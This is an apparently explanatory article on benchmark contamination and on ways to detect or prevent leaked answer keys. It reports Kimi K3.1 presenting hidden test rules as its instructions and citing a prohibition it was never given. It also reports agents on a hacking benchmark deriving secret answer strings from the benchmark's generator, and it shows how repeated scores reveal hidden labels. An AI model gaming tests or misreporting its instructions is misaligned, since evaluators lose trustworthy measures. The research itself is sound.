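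Leaked answers are only one explanation. A model may also prefer the option in a certain position, or the correct option may look more plausible than the others. Cao and colleagues tested for a position preference by shuffling the options, and the models' average score on the harder ARC questions fell only from 38.4% to 38.2%. To test whether the correct options looked more plausible, they kept each correct option and replaced the wrong ones with wrong options from other questions. Qwen2-72B's score on MMLU then fell from 48.8% to 35.3%.

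If plausibility explained the whole score, the score should have stayed at 48.8%. Cao and colleagues suggest that the models had memorised particular sets of options along with their answers. But replacing the options also removes clues that don't depend on memory. A model given four related options can often guess the question's topic or spot the odd one out, and unrelated options make both harder. The score of 35.3% with unrelated options is still well above the 25% expected from guessing, so some correct options do seem to be recognisable on their own.

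In a more controlled experiment, Cao and colleagues trained models on the test items from 15 subjects in a benchmark. They then tested the models on those subjects and 15 others, without the questions, and compared the results.

| Model and benchmark | Leaked subjects | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, MMLU | 30.8% → 63.1% | 27.7% → 36.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, CMMLU (Chinese exams) | 33.3% → 62.9% | 32.0% → 34.4% |

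Leaking the items raised scores when the questions were withheld, and most of the gain was specific to the leaked subjects. The 9-point gain on the other MMLU subjects may come from learning how the question writers phrase correct and incorrect options. The experiment shows that a leak can cause a high score on this test, but not that a high score always means a leak.

It also didn't include a model trained on questions and options without answers. Such a model might recognise a set of options, recall the question that goes with them, and answer it from its own knowledge. A strong model could therefore do well on this test without having seen the answer key. Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens.

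Cao and colleagues also used the method to identify individual leaked items. They shuffled the options of each item four times and flagged the item if the model chose the gold answer at least twice. In a mixture of 5,000 leaked HellaSwag items and 5,000 clean MMLU items, they flagged 85% of the leaked items, and 76% of the flagged items had leaked.

Those figures imply that the method also flagged about 26% of the clean items, which is how often a random guesser would get at least two out of four right. In a benchmark where only a tenth of the items had leaked, about three quarters of the flagged items would be clean. Requiring all four choices to be correct lowers the false alarms to about 5% of clean items but catches only 58% of the leaked ones. A mixture of leaked and clean items from the same benchmark would have been a fairer test, because the method might partly be distinguishing HellaSwag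 from MMLU.

### Changing a task so that the old answer is wrong

A tester can also alter an item so that the remembered answer is wrong. If the Milky Way question asked about the distance between cities instead of galaxies, the correct option would change from the light-year to the kilometre. A model that still chose the light-year would probably be responding to the original item. Wei and colleagues saw such errors when they leaked one WinoGrande item from each pair and tested models on the other.

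Giving the original answer to an altered question is more informative than a lower score, because a question that is just harder should produce a variety of wrong answers. But it doesn't prove that the answer leaked, since a model that had seen the original question without its answer might overlook the change and work out the answer to the version it remembered.

Coding tasks give stronger evidence when their hidden tests, which are part of the answer key, check for arbitrary rules that the instructions don't mention, because a model can't work out those rules by solving the task.

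In *Kimi K3.1 Pro Recalls and Enforces Hidden Test Rules* (November 2026), Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker of R40 Research studied Kimi K3.1 on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark in which models complete tasks on a computer's command line. As Qin and colleagues summarise the report, Kimi K3.1 stated rules from the hidden tests as if they were part of its instructions in 23.3% of its attempts. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. When Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task file to contradict one of the rules, K3.1 kept following the old rule.

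Qin and colleagues repeated the first part of this study on Terminal-Bench 4.0 with their own set-up. They had each model attempt the tasks once, and a second model checked the reasoning from each attempt for hidden rules that had not appeared in the instructions or any tool output. In a separate test, they wrote the beginning of the model's reasoning so that it would continue by listing the instructions it had received.

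| Setting | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| While solving the task | 9 of 63 tasks (14.3%) | 1 of 63 (1.6%) |
| When led to list its instructions | 34 of 66 tasks (51.5%) | 6 of 66 (9.1%) |

One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale. The hidden tests require each voice to stay within a certain range, but the instructions don't give the ranges. When led to list its instructions, K3.1 gave all four ranges. In a task about measuring radioactivity in food, K3.1 considered adding a correction to its calculation and had a scientific reason to do so. It left the correction out because of a prohibition it attributed to its instructions, which contained no such rule. The hidden tests accepted its answer.

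K3.1 may have guessed some of these rules. Textbooks give standard ranges for choral voices, and an experienced programmer can often predict what a test will check. The automatic judge may also have counted some vague matches, and Qin and colleagues describe its findings as candidates. But K3.1 produced such statements much more often than Kimi K3, which provides a rough baseline for a similar model without the same exposure. Together with the edited task, this makes it likely that K3.1 had trained on the contents of some hidden tests. The results don't show how the tests got into its training. K3.1 treated the rules as instructions, possibly because it trained on versions of the tasks that spelled them out.

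*MaxxBench*, which Gavin Lo and Justin Lo released in October 2026, makes small changes to 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software engineering problems. A changed task might require lowercase file names. Lo and Lo updated the tests and reference solutions to match, and found that many models did much worse on the changed tasks.

Qin and colleagues ran two models on both versions. The success rate of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and that of Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. These drops could mean that the models had learned the original tasks too closely, but an extra requirement can also make a task harder for a model that has never seen it. Both models lost a similar amount, so telling these explanations apart would require testing a third model that certainly didn't train on DeepSWE.

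Running the failed attempts against the original tests would show which of them solved the old task. It would not show why, since a model can overlook a small instruction or repeat a solution it has learned. The result on the edited Terminal-Bench task would be just as ambiguous on its own, but it is much more convincing because K3.1's output also included rules that it had never been given.

### Comparing old items with new ones

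The most familiar check is to write new questions and see whether a model does worse on them. Hugh Zhang and colleagues did this in 2024 with GSM1k, a set of school mathematics problems modelled on GSM8K. If the new questions are of the same kind and difficulty as the old ones, the drop in score measures how much the old score was inflated.

Developers who replace a benchmark usually want to correct its faults and give better models more room to improve, so most new benchmarks aren't designed to be as hard as the old ones were. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gives both leaked training data and flawed tests as reasons for dropping a widely used set of SWE-bench tasks, and recommends SWE-bench Pro instead. A model's scores on the two would differ for reasons unrelated to leaks.

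*FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), from Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin, is a recent example. The benchmark tests whether a model's code is good enough for a software project's maintainers to accept. In October 2026, Cognition published scores for the same six models on the new version and the previous one.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
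| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |

All six models did worse, but Cognition had made the tasks harder. The reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines of code than before, and the grading is stricter. The drops are very uneven, and SWE-2 fell from third place to last. A change in rank is more suspicious than a general decline, because a harder test lowers every model's score. But models that perform similarly on easier tasks can also differ on harder ones. SWE-2 may have trained on tasks like the old ones, or it may be weaker at large changes.

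A drop from old items to new ones can have three parts:

$$\text{old score} - \text{new score} = D + I + A$$

$D$ is the difference in difficulty, $I$ is the inflation from leaked test items, and $A$ is the advantage from training on other material that resembles the old items more than the new ones. If a score drops by 12 points and difficulty accounts for 4 of them, the other 8 could come from leaked answers, but they could equally come from practice on thousands of imitation problems, with no test items in the training data.

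Rewording the old questions instead of replacing them removes some of these differences but adds others. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* reports that average accuracy on 100 MMLU questions fell from 61.5% to 56.4% after GPT-4o reworded them, though GPT-4o's own score rose by 9 points. With so few questions, a change of this size could easily be due to chance, and a reworded question may be clearer or vaguer than the original. DeepSeek-R1 also scored only 29% on the original questions, far below its usual MMLU score, which suggests a fault in the testing.

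To distinguish memorised answers from the effects of practice, a tester needs new items made the same way as the old ones. Practice should help equally with both, while memorised answers should help only with the old ones. Even if a model scores as well on the new items, it may still have been trained on the benchmark. When Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on half of MuSR with worked answers, its score on the other half rose by just as much, so comparing the two halves would not have revealed the training.

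## How benchmark authors protect answer keys and report leakage

Tests of finished models often can't show whether the answers leaked, so many benchmark authors try to prevent leaks. Some safeguards protect both the question and the answer, and others protect only one.

| Safeguard | Protects questions? | Protects answers? | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public questions, labels on a server | No | Yes | Someone else labels the questions, or repeated scores reveal the labels |
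| Fully held-out set | Yes, until someone tests a company's model on it | Yes | The company keeps the questions it receives |
| Canary string | Only if developers filter for it | Only if developers filter for it | Copies circulate without the string |
| Encrypted files with a public password | From crawlers | From crawlers | Someone posts the decrypted text |
| Questions that nobody has answered | No | Yes, because no key exists | Someone publishes a solution |
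| Questions stored as a model's internal states | In principle | No | Someone recovers the text |
| Randomised answers | No | Partly | A weak model can train on the key and stay below the ceiling |

### Labels on a server

GLUE, a collection of language tasks that includes QNLI and SST-2, publishes its test questions but keeps the labels on a server that scores researchers' predictions. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025), a survey, notes that hiding the labels makes it hard for outsiders to verify results or study a model's errors. The survey also lists HumanEval as a benchmark with hidden answers, but HumanEval's reference solutions are public, and ERNIE could recite nearly all of them.

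*Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text* (Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues, 2023) calls hidden labels a partial mitigation. Crawlers can still collect the questions, and a developer who doesn't recognise them may pay people to answer them. The model then trains on the questions and correct answers even though the answer key never leaked. A developer can also make pseudo-labels, as in TTRL.

Sometimes the labels are already public. If a benchmark asks whether an Amazon review is positive, the star rating is on the same web page as the review. RAFT had this weakness too. Jacovi and colleagues advise against building tests from such material and recommend publishing the original context of each item, so that others can check whether it gives away the answer.

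Many researchers avoid the server by reporting results on the development set, the part of a dataset meant for use while building a model. Hiding the test labels does not protect those results. Jacovi and colleagues looked at five datasets with leaderboards run by the Allen Institute for AI. They found that researchers had reported development set results instead of using the leaderboard for an average of 4.2 models per dataset.

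### Held-out sets

A fully held-out set keeps both questions and answers private, but testing a commercial model on it requires sending the questions to the company's computers. Jacovi and colleagues recommend refusing to test a model unless the company offers a way to exclude the data from training.

The survey describes one alternative, TRUCE, which uses secure computing methods to run a model on a private test so that the test's owner doesn't see the model's weights and the model's owner doesn't see the test. This requires extra computation.

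Readers also have to trust whoever holds a private test, because they can't inspect the questions and are unlikely to find any mistakes in the answer key.

### Canaries and encryption

A *canary string* is a long random code that benchmark authors put in their files. Developers can search their training data for the code and delete any document that contains it. If developers don't, anyone can later test whether the model assigns the code a higher probability than other random codes, which would suggest that it trained on the files. BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks, includes a test of this kind, which *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes as a diagnosis after the fact.

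Canaries depend on cooperation, and they didn't keep BIG-bench out of GPT-4's training data. Jacovi and colleagues report that OpenAI found the benchmark too compromised to use. A blogger who quotes one question will normally leave out the canary. *We built a tool to protect your dataset from simple scrapers*, which introduces a free tool for sharing datasets, warns that canaries can also be stripped from documents. The tool also checks that visitors are human before they can download a dataset, but a determined scraper can get past the check for a fraction of a cent.

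Authors who keep questions and answers in separate files could put a different canary in each, because a single canary can't show whether a model trained on the questions, the answers or both. A model that had memorised only the question file's canary would then probably have trained on the questions without the key.

Jacovi and colleagues propose encrypting the test files and publishing the password next to them. A password-protected zip file is enough. The aim is to keep out automated web crawlers, which won't enter a password, while letting any researcher open the files. Ordinary compression isn't safe because some crawlers unpack compressed files. Jacovi and colleagues also recommend a licence that forbids distributing altered versions, which would include decrypted copies.

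Encryption protects questions and answers equally well against accidental leakage, and it takes almost no effort. It does not stop a developer who wants to cheat, and Jacovi and colleagues say they assume developers act in good faith. It also fails if a dataset website displays the decrypted items in its viewer, or if researchers print examples in their papers. Jacovi and colleagues therefore want worked examples in evaluation prompts kept out of plain text too.

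### Publishing answers but hiding questions

In *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026) propose reversing GLUE's approach by publishing a benchmark's answers in plain text and its questions in a form that models can use but not train on.

When a language model processes a question, it computes a set of numbers for each token at each layer and stores them in a *key-value cache*. The model can start writing an answer with only this cache and one further set of numbers for the last token, but next-token training requires the tokens themselves. Benchmark authors could therefore run each question through a widely used "anchor" model and publish the resulting numbers instead of the text. Anyone testing a different model would first have to translate the numbers into that model's format.

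The plain-text answers would do little harm by themselves. A model learns nothing from a list of answer letters without the questions, and in Kocyigit and colleagues' experiments, leaked translations without their source texts raised scores only slightly.

It is less clear that the questions would stay hidden. Al-Lawati and colleagues cite attacks that recover text from a cache, although these work less well on many newer models. Anyone with the anchor model might also recover a question more easily by adding an instruction to repeat it, since a model that can answer a question from its cache can probably follow that instruction too.

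The proposal has practical problems too. For a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, a cache for 100,000 tokens takes up 50 gigabytes, or about 350 megabytes with extreme compression. The method also doesn't suit conversations or tasks where the model acts in a changing environment. Al-Lawati and colleagues base their argument on earlier work on translating between models and have not tested a benchmark of this kind.

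### Questions that nobody has answered

Another way to protect an answer key is to test models before publishing it. First Proof, a project that tests AI on research mathematics, ran five systems on ten problems between 2 and 5 October 2026, then published the problems with their human solutions on 14 October (First Proof, 2026). The same problems can't give a clean test of models trained after that date.

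A benchmark can also use problems with no known answer, so that there is no answer key to leak. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, chose 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Of the five systems tested, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%) and the others solved none.

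Even when a problem is open, the published literature may still contain most of a solution, or a complete one that nobody has connected to the problem. Adamczewski and Bloom say that their benchmark doesn't remove this difficulty, because it can be hard to judge how much of a solution is new. The supply of problems is also limited, since once someone publishes a solution, a later model may train on it.

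*FrontierMath: Open Problems*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, also uses unsolved questions. Epoch AI publishes the questions and sells access to the solution-checking programs on the same terms to every buyer. A developer could use such a program to reward a model in training, much as it could use a verifier with a gold answer. But the model would earn a reward only after finding a solution, which would be new mathematics. The training would inflate only the model's score on later attempts at the same problem.

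### Questions typed into a chatbot

Researchers can leak a test by using it to evaluate a model. Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024), in *Leak, Cheat, Repeat*, examined papers that evaluated ChatGPT between its release in November 2022 and early October 2023. OpenAI's policy allowed it to train on text that people entered on the ChatGPT website, but from March 2023 it excluded text sent through the API.

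Balloccu and colleagues found that 90 of 212 relevant papers had used the ChatGPT website. By their count, OpenAI received about 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets this way, including more than half of the datasets almost in full. Users could opt out of training, but the researchers found no sign that anyone had.

These figures count samples that OpenAI could have trained on, and they don't show that it trained on any of them. The count is also rough, because Balloccu and colleagues assumed that researchers had sent the whole dataset if their paper didn't mention taking a sample. About 94% of the samples come from datasets that Balloccu and colleagues counted whole, without separating test items from training items.

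Most of this exposure involved questions without answers. Balloccu and colleagues argue that it is still serious, because the questions came with instructions and a model can improve by training on such prompts even without labels. In Dubey's experiment with Mistral, prompts from the test helped no more than other prompts for the same task, which suggests that this improvement is domain adaptation.

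Some researchers did send the answers, either by using labelled items as worked examples or by giving ChatGPT a correct answer and asking it to grade another response. Even if the key is hidden, answers can arrive after the questions, because a user may correct the chatbot's mistake in the next message or the company may pay someone to write a better response.

### How scores reveal labels

A server that never shows its labels still gives out some information about them with every score. Suppose a test has four yes-or-no questions, and the hidden key is yes, no, no, yes. Someone who knows nothing about the subject could send these submissions:

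| Submission | Score | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, yes, yes | 2 out of 4 | Two of the answers are yes |
| no, yes, yes, yes | 1 out of 4 | Answer 1 is yes |
| yes, no, yes, yes | 3 out of 4 | Answer 2 is no |
| yes, yes, no, yes | 3 out of 4 | Answer 3 is no |

Two answers are yes, but only one of the first three is, so answer 4 must be yes, which completes the key using only four scores.

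With 1,000 yes-or-no questions, this method takes 1,000 submissions. Cleverer combinations take fewer, but no method is guaranteed to recover the key in fewer than about 100. The key can contain 1,000 bits of information, and a score out of 1,000 has only 1,001 possible values, so each submission reveals at most about 10 bits.

The same leak can happen without any attempt to cheat. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions of a model, all with a true accuracy of 70%, to a 1,000-question test. Chance would move each score by about 1.4 points, and the best of 20 independent scores would average about 2.7 points too high. Real versions of a model make many of the same mistakes, so the bias would usually be smaller. A developer who picks the version with the best score is still using the hidden labels, even though none appeared in the training data.

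A benchmark's owner can limit the number of submissions or round the scores. Rounding to whole percentages leaves 101 possible values, which cuts the information in each score to less than 7 bits. It is safer to score one part of the test during development and keep the rest for a single final score.

### Randomised answers

In *How Can I Publish My LLM Benchmark Without Giving the True Answers Away?* (2025), Ishida and colleagues suggested a way to publish a key without fully revealing the answers. They change each question so that it has several acceptable answers, then pick one at random as the gold answer. Without seeing the key, even a perfect model can only guess which one they picked, which limits its expected score. A score clearly above that limit suggests that the model trained on the key.

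In a simple version, a question might read, "Work out 6 × 7, then either give the result or add 1 to it, choosing at random." The acceptable answers are 42 and 43, and the benchmark's author tosses a coin to decide which to publish. If a model that hasn't seen the key answers 42 with probability $q$, its chance of matching the published answer is

$$q \times \tfrac{1}{2} + (1 - q) \times \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

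The ceiling is 50% whatever the model does. With $k$ equally likely answers, it is $1/k$.

A perfect model will sometimes score above the ceiling by luck. On 100 questions, it has about a 3% chance of scoring 60% or more. On 1,000 questions, it has about the same chance of scoring 53% or more.

This test separates the two kinds of exposure better than most checks on finished models. Training on the questions or on pseudo-labels can't take a model above the ceiling, however accurate its arithmetic, because the questions contain no information about the coin toss. However, a developer who scores many versions against the published key and reports the best could exceed the ceiling slightly through selection alone.

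The method can miss leaks in weak models. If a model can solve a share $a$ of the problems and recalls a share $r$ of the published answers, its expected score is

$$r + (1 - r)\,\frac{a}{2}.$$

Recalling 20% of the key raises a perfect model's score from 50% to 60%. A model that solves 40% of the problems starts at 20% and must recall more than 37.5% of the key to exceed the 50% ceiling.

A model that trains on the published key can also learn most of each answer, since anyone who sees 43 knows that the true result is 42 or 43. The random choice also halves the differences between models' scores. Two models that solve 80% and 70% of the problems would score about 40% and 35%, so the benchmark needs more questions to tell them apart.

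### FrontierMath

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, in November 2024. OpenAI had paid for it, but Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose this and received it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model that December. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known that an AI company was the sponsor.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later described who had access to the problems and solutions. OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems, and had the statements and solutions for all except a set of 50, for which it would get only the statements. Epoch AI was still finalising this set when it wrote the clarification, so the set couldn't have been used to check the results that OpenAI had announced in December. Epoch AI could test any company's models on the benchmark but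 couldn't share the problems with others without OpenAI's written permission.

Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI said of the FrontierMath benchmark that Epoch AI and OpenAI had "a verbal agreement that these materials will not be used in model training". In the discussion of *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader urged Epoch AI to get the agreement in writing. *some lessons from the openai frontiermath debacle*, another post there, pointed out that OpenAI was able to train on most of the solutions. OpenAI said that it hadn't used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3.

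OpenAI's denial covers more than the agreement did, but only for those two models. A promise not to train on the problems would still let a company use them to choose between versions of a model, which leaks label information in the same way as repeated leaderboard scores.

The 50-problem set deliberately creates question-only exposure. If OpenAI had trained on the solutions it held, its models should do better on the other 250 problems than on these 50, provided the two groups are equally hard. The comparison can detect only a large effect. For a model that solves 30% of the problems, chance would often produce a gap of 7 points, so only a gap of about 14 points or more would be convincing. The set also doesn't rule out training on pseudo-labels or on solutions written by mathematicians OpenAI might hire. Withholding the statements too would have helped only until Epoch AI first tested an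 OpenAI model on them through OpenAI's own service.

In June 2026, Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 338 problems, 12 of them public. As of November 2026, it still stated that OpenAI "has exclusive access to a subset of the benchmark", without giving the subset's size.

Epoch AI's corrections to the gold answers offer a new way to look for leaks. A model that repeatedly gave the old, wrong answers would probably have trained on the earlier key, although some of the mistakes may be ones any solver could make.

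### Correcting a score with planted items

After a test has leaked, a developer may still be able to estimate what the score would have been without the leak. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, propose that developers plant a few test items in the training data.

The planted items show what memorisation looks like in that particular model. The developer measures how predictable the model finds them, does the same for items that were kept out of training, and fits a curve that converts predictability into a probability of contamination. For every other item $i$ on the test, the curve gives an estimate $m_i$ that the model trained on it. A second model, which serves as a guide to difficulty, gives an estimate $c_i$ that the tested model would have got the item right without a leak. The corrected score is

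$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[m_i c_i + (1 - m_i)\,y_i\big],$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if it didn't. A correct answer on an item with $m_i = 0.8$ and $c_i = 0.4$ counts as 0.52 of a point.

Wei and colleagues tried this on the *Hubble* models, where each contaminated model has a clean twin that provides the true score. They drew test sets of 500 items, 30% of them contaminated, and compared the corrected score with the twin's. The table gives the typical error on MMLU in percentage points. In the last two columns, the contaminated items had 64 or 256 copies and were either the easiest or the hardest.

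| Method | 1 copy | 16 copies | 64 or 256 copies | Easy items leaked | Hard items leaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.8 | 6.4 | 13.1 | 0.5 | 29.2 |
| Give less weight to items that look memorised | 1.7 | 4.5 | 6.4 | 7.5 | 22.3 |
| Replace every result with $c_i$ | 3.5 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 15.5 | 10.5 |
| Combine both, as in the formula | 2.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 11.2 | 15.4 |

The combined method works very well when the leaked items are a random selection. It is harmful when the leaked items are easy, because the model would have answered them correctly anyway. A developer usually doesn't know which items leaked, so they can't tell which case applies.

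Ten planted items are enough to fit the curve for memorisation, and planted Wikipedia passages often work nearly as well as test items. Estimating $c_i$ takes several hundred items. The method needs the developer's cooperation, and Wei and colleagues tested it only on exact copies.

They also planted only complete items with their answers, and measured predictability over the question and answer together. If a question had leaked without its answer, its text could be just as predictable, and the method would correct a result that was never inflated. To avoid this, a developer could plant some questions without answers and fit a separate curve for them.

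### An audit of what developers disclose

Readers can judge a score better if its publisher reports what leaked. OpenAI and Meta have published overlap results for some models, but Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, found that such reporting is rare. They divide contamination into five types:

- *Direct:* the test items are in the training data.
- *Derivative:* the training data includes the material from which the items were written, such as the published case reports behind a private medical test.
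- *Temporal:* the model trained on later news that reveals the answer to a forecasting question.
- *Distributional:* the model trained on so many similar items that it can follow their pattern without the intended reasoning.
- *Acquired:* the model finds the answer during the test.

They argue that a private test set prevents only direct contamination. Acquired contamination can make an answer key useless even if the key never left its owner's computers. In July 2026, OpenAI tested agents on a hacking benchmark where each task's answer is a secret string. The agents worked out how the benchmark generated these strings and could then produce the answer to any task. OpenAI said the method could be recovered from the benchmark's published code.

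Angulo and colleagues designed a form to accompany a published score. It covers results for subgroups, the effort spent getting the best performance from the model, the five types of contamination, and whether others can generate new items. For each type of contamination, the developer enters "controlled", "not controlled", "unknown" or "not applicable". They encourage developers to explain an "unknown", since it could mean either that nobody was able to check or that nobody tried.

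They then asked two outside coders to look for this information in 41 documents: 12 reports that companies published about their own models, 20 benchmark papers and nine third-party evaluations. The coders judged only the first capability score in each document, so a company that described its checks for another benchmark got no credit for them.

The coders often disagreed. Angulo and colleagues measured agreement with *kappa*, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Across the eight pieces of information, kappa ranged from 0.00 to 0.35, with a median of 0.21. One coder judged some documents twice, and the kappa between their earlier and later choices was 0.84.

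Some of the low kappa values are misleading. For derivative contamination, the coders agreed on 79% of documents, but kappa was zero because they marked it absent almost every time and chance alone would produce that much agreement. Disagreement was a more serious problem for acquired contamination, where they agreed on only 55%. Many of those disagreements were about whether the model could look up answers.

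One of the researchers settled the disputed cases. In the resulting count, 5% of the 38 documents kept in the analysis fully reported a control for direct contamination, and 21% at least mentioned one. None of the 12 company reports mentioned one for the score in question. No document covered all five types. The exact percentages are uncertain because of the disagreements, but the rate for direct contamination would still be low even with a fair amount of coding error.

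### A disclosure with separate entries

Angulo and colleagues' form has one entry for direct contamination, covering questions and labels together. In their worked example, the entry is marked "controlled" partly because the authors hadn't published the test questions with their labels. A reader can't tell whether the questions alone were public.

A disclosure could have one column for questions and another for answers. This invented example describes a model's score on a test of 1,000 questions:

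| Stage | Questions | Gold answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Found 300 of 1,000 | Found beside 120 of those 300 |
| Fine-tuning | Searched, none found | Searched, none found |
| Reinforcement learning | None used as tasks | None used for rewards |
| Model-written answers | No training on test questions with such answers | Not applicable |
| Chat logs used in training | Unknown: not checked | Unknown: not checked |
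| Choosing a version | Ran six versions on the test | Used the scores to choose one |
| During the test | Supplied in the prompt | No network access; logs reviewed |

The developer would then give the score for each group of items:

| Items | Number | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No match found | 700 | 427 | 61.0% |
| Question found without its answer | 180 | 108 | 60.0% |
| Question and answer found | 120 | 93 | 77.5% |
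| All | 1,000 | 628 | 62.8% |

If the groups are equally difficult, the leaked answers added about 2 points to the overall score. The leaked questions appear to have added nothing, but there are only 180 of them, too few to rule out a gain of several points on that group.
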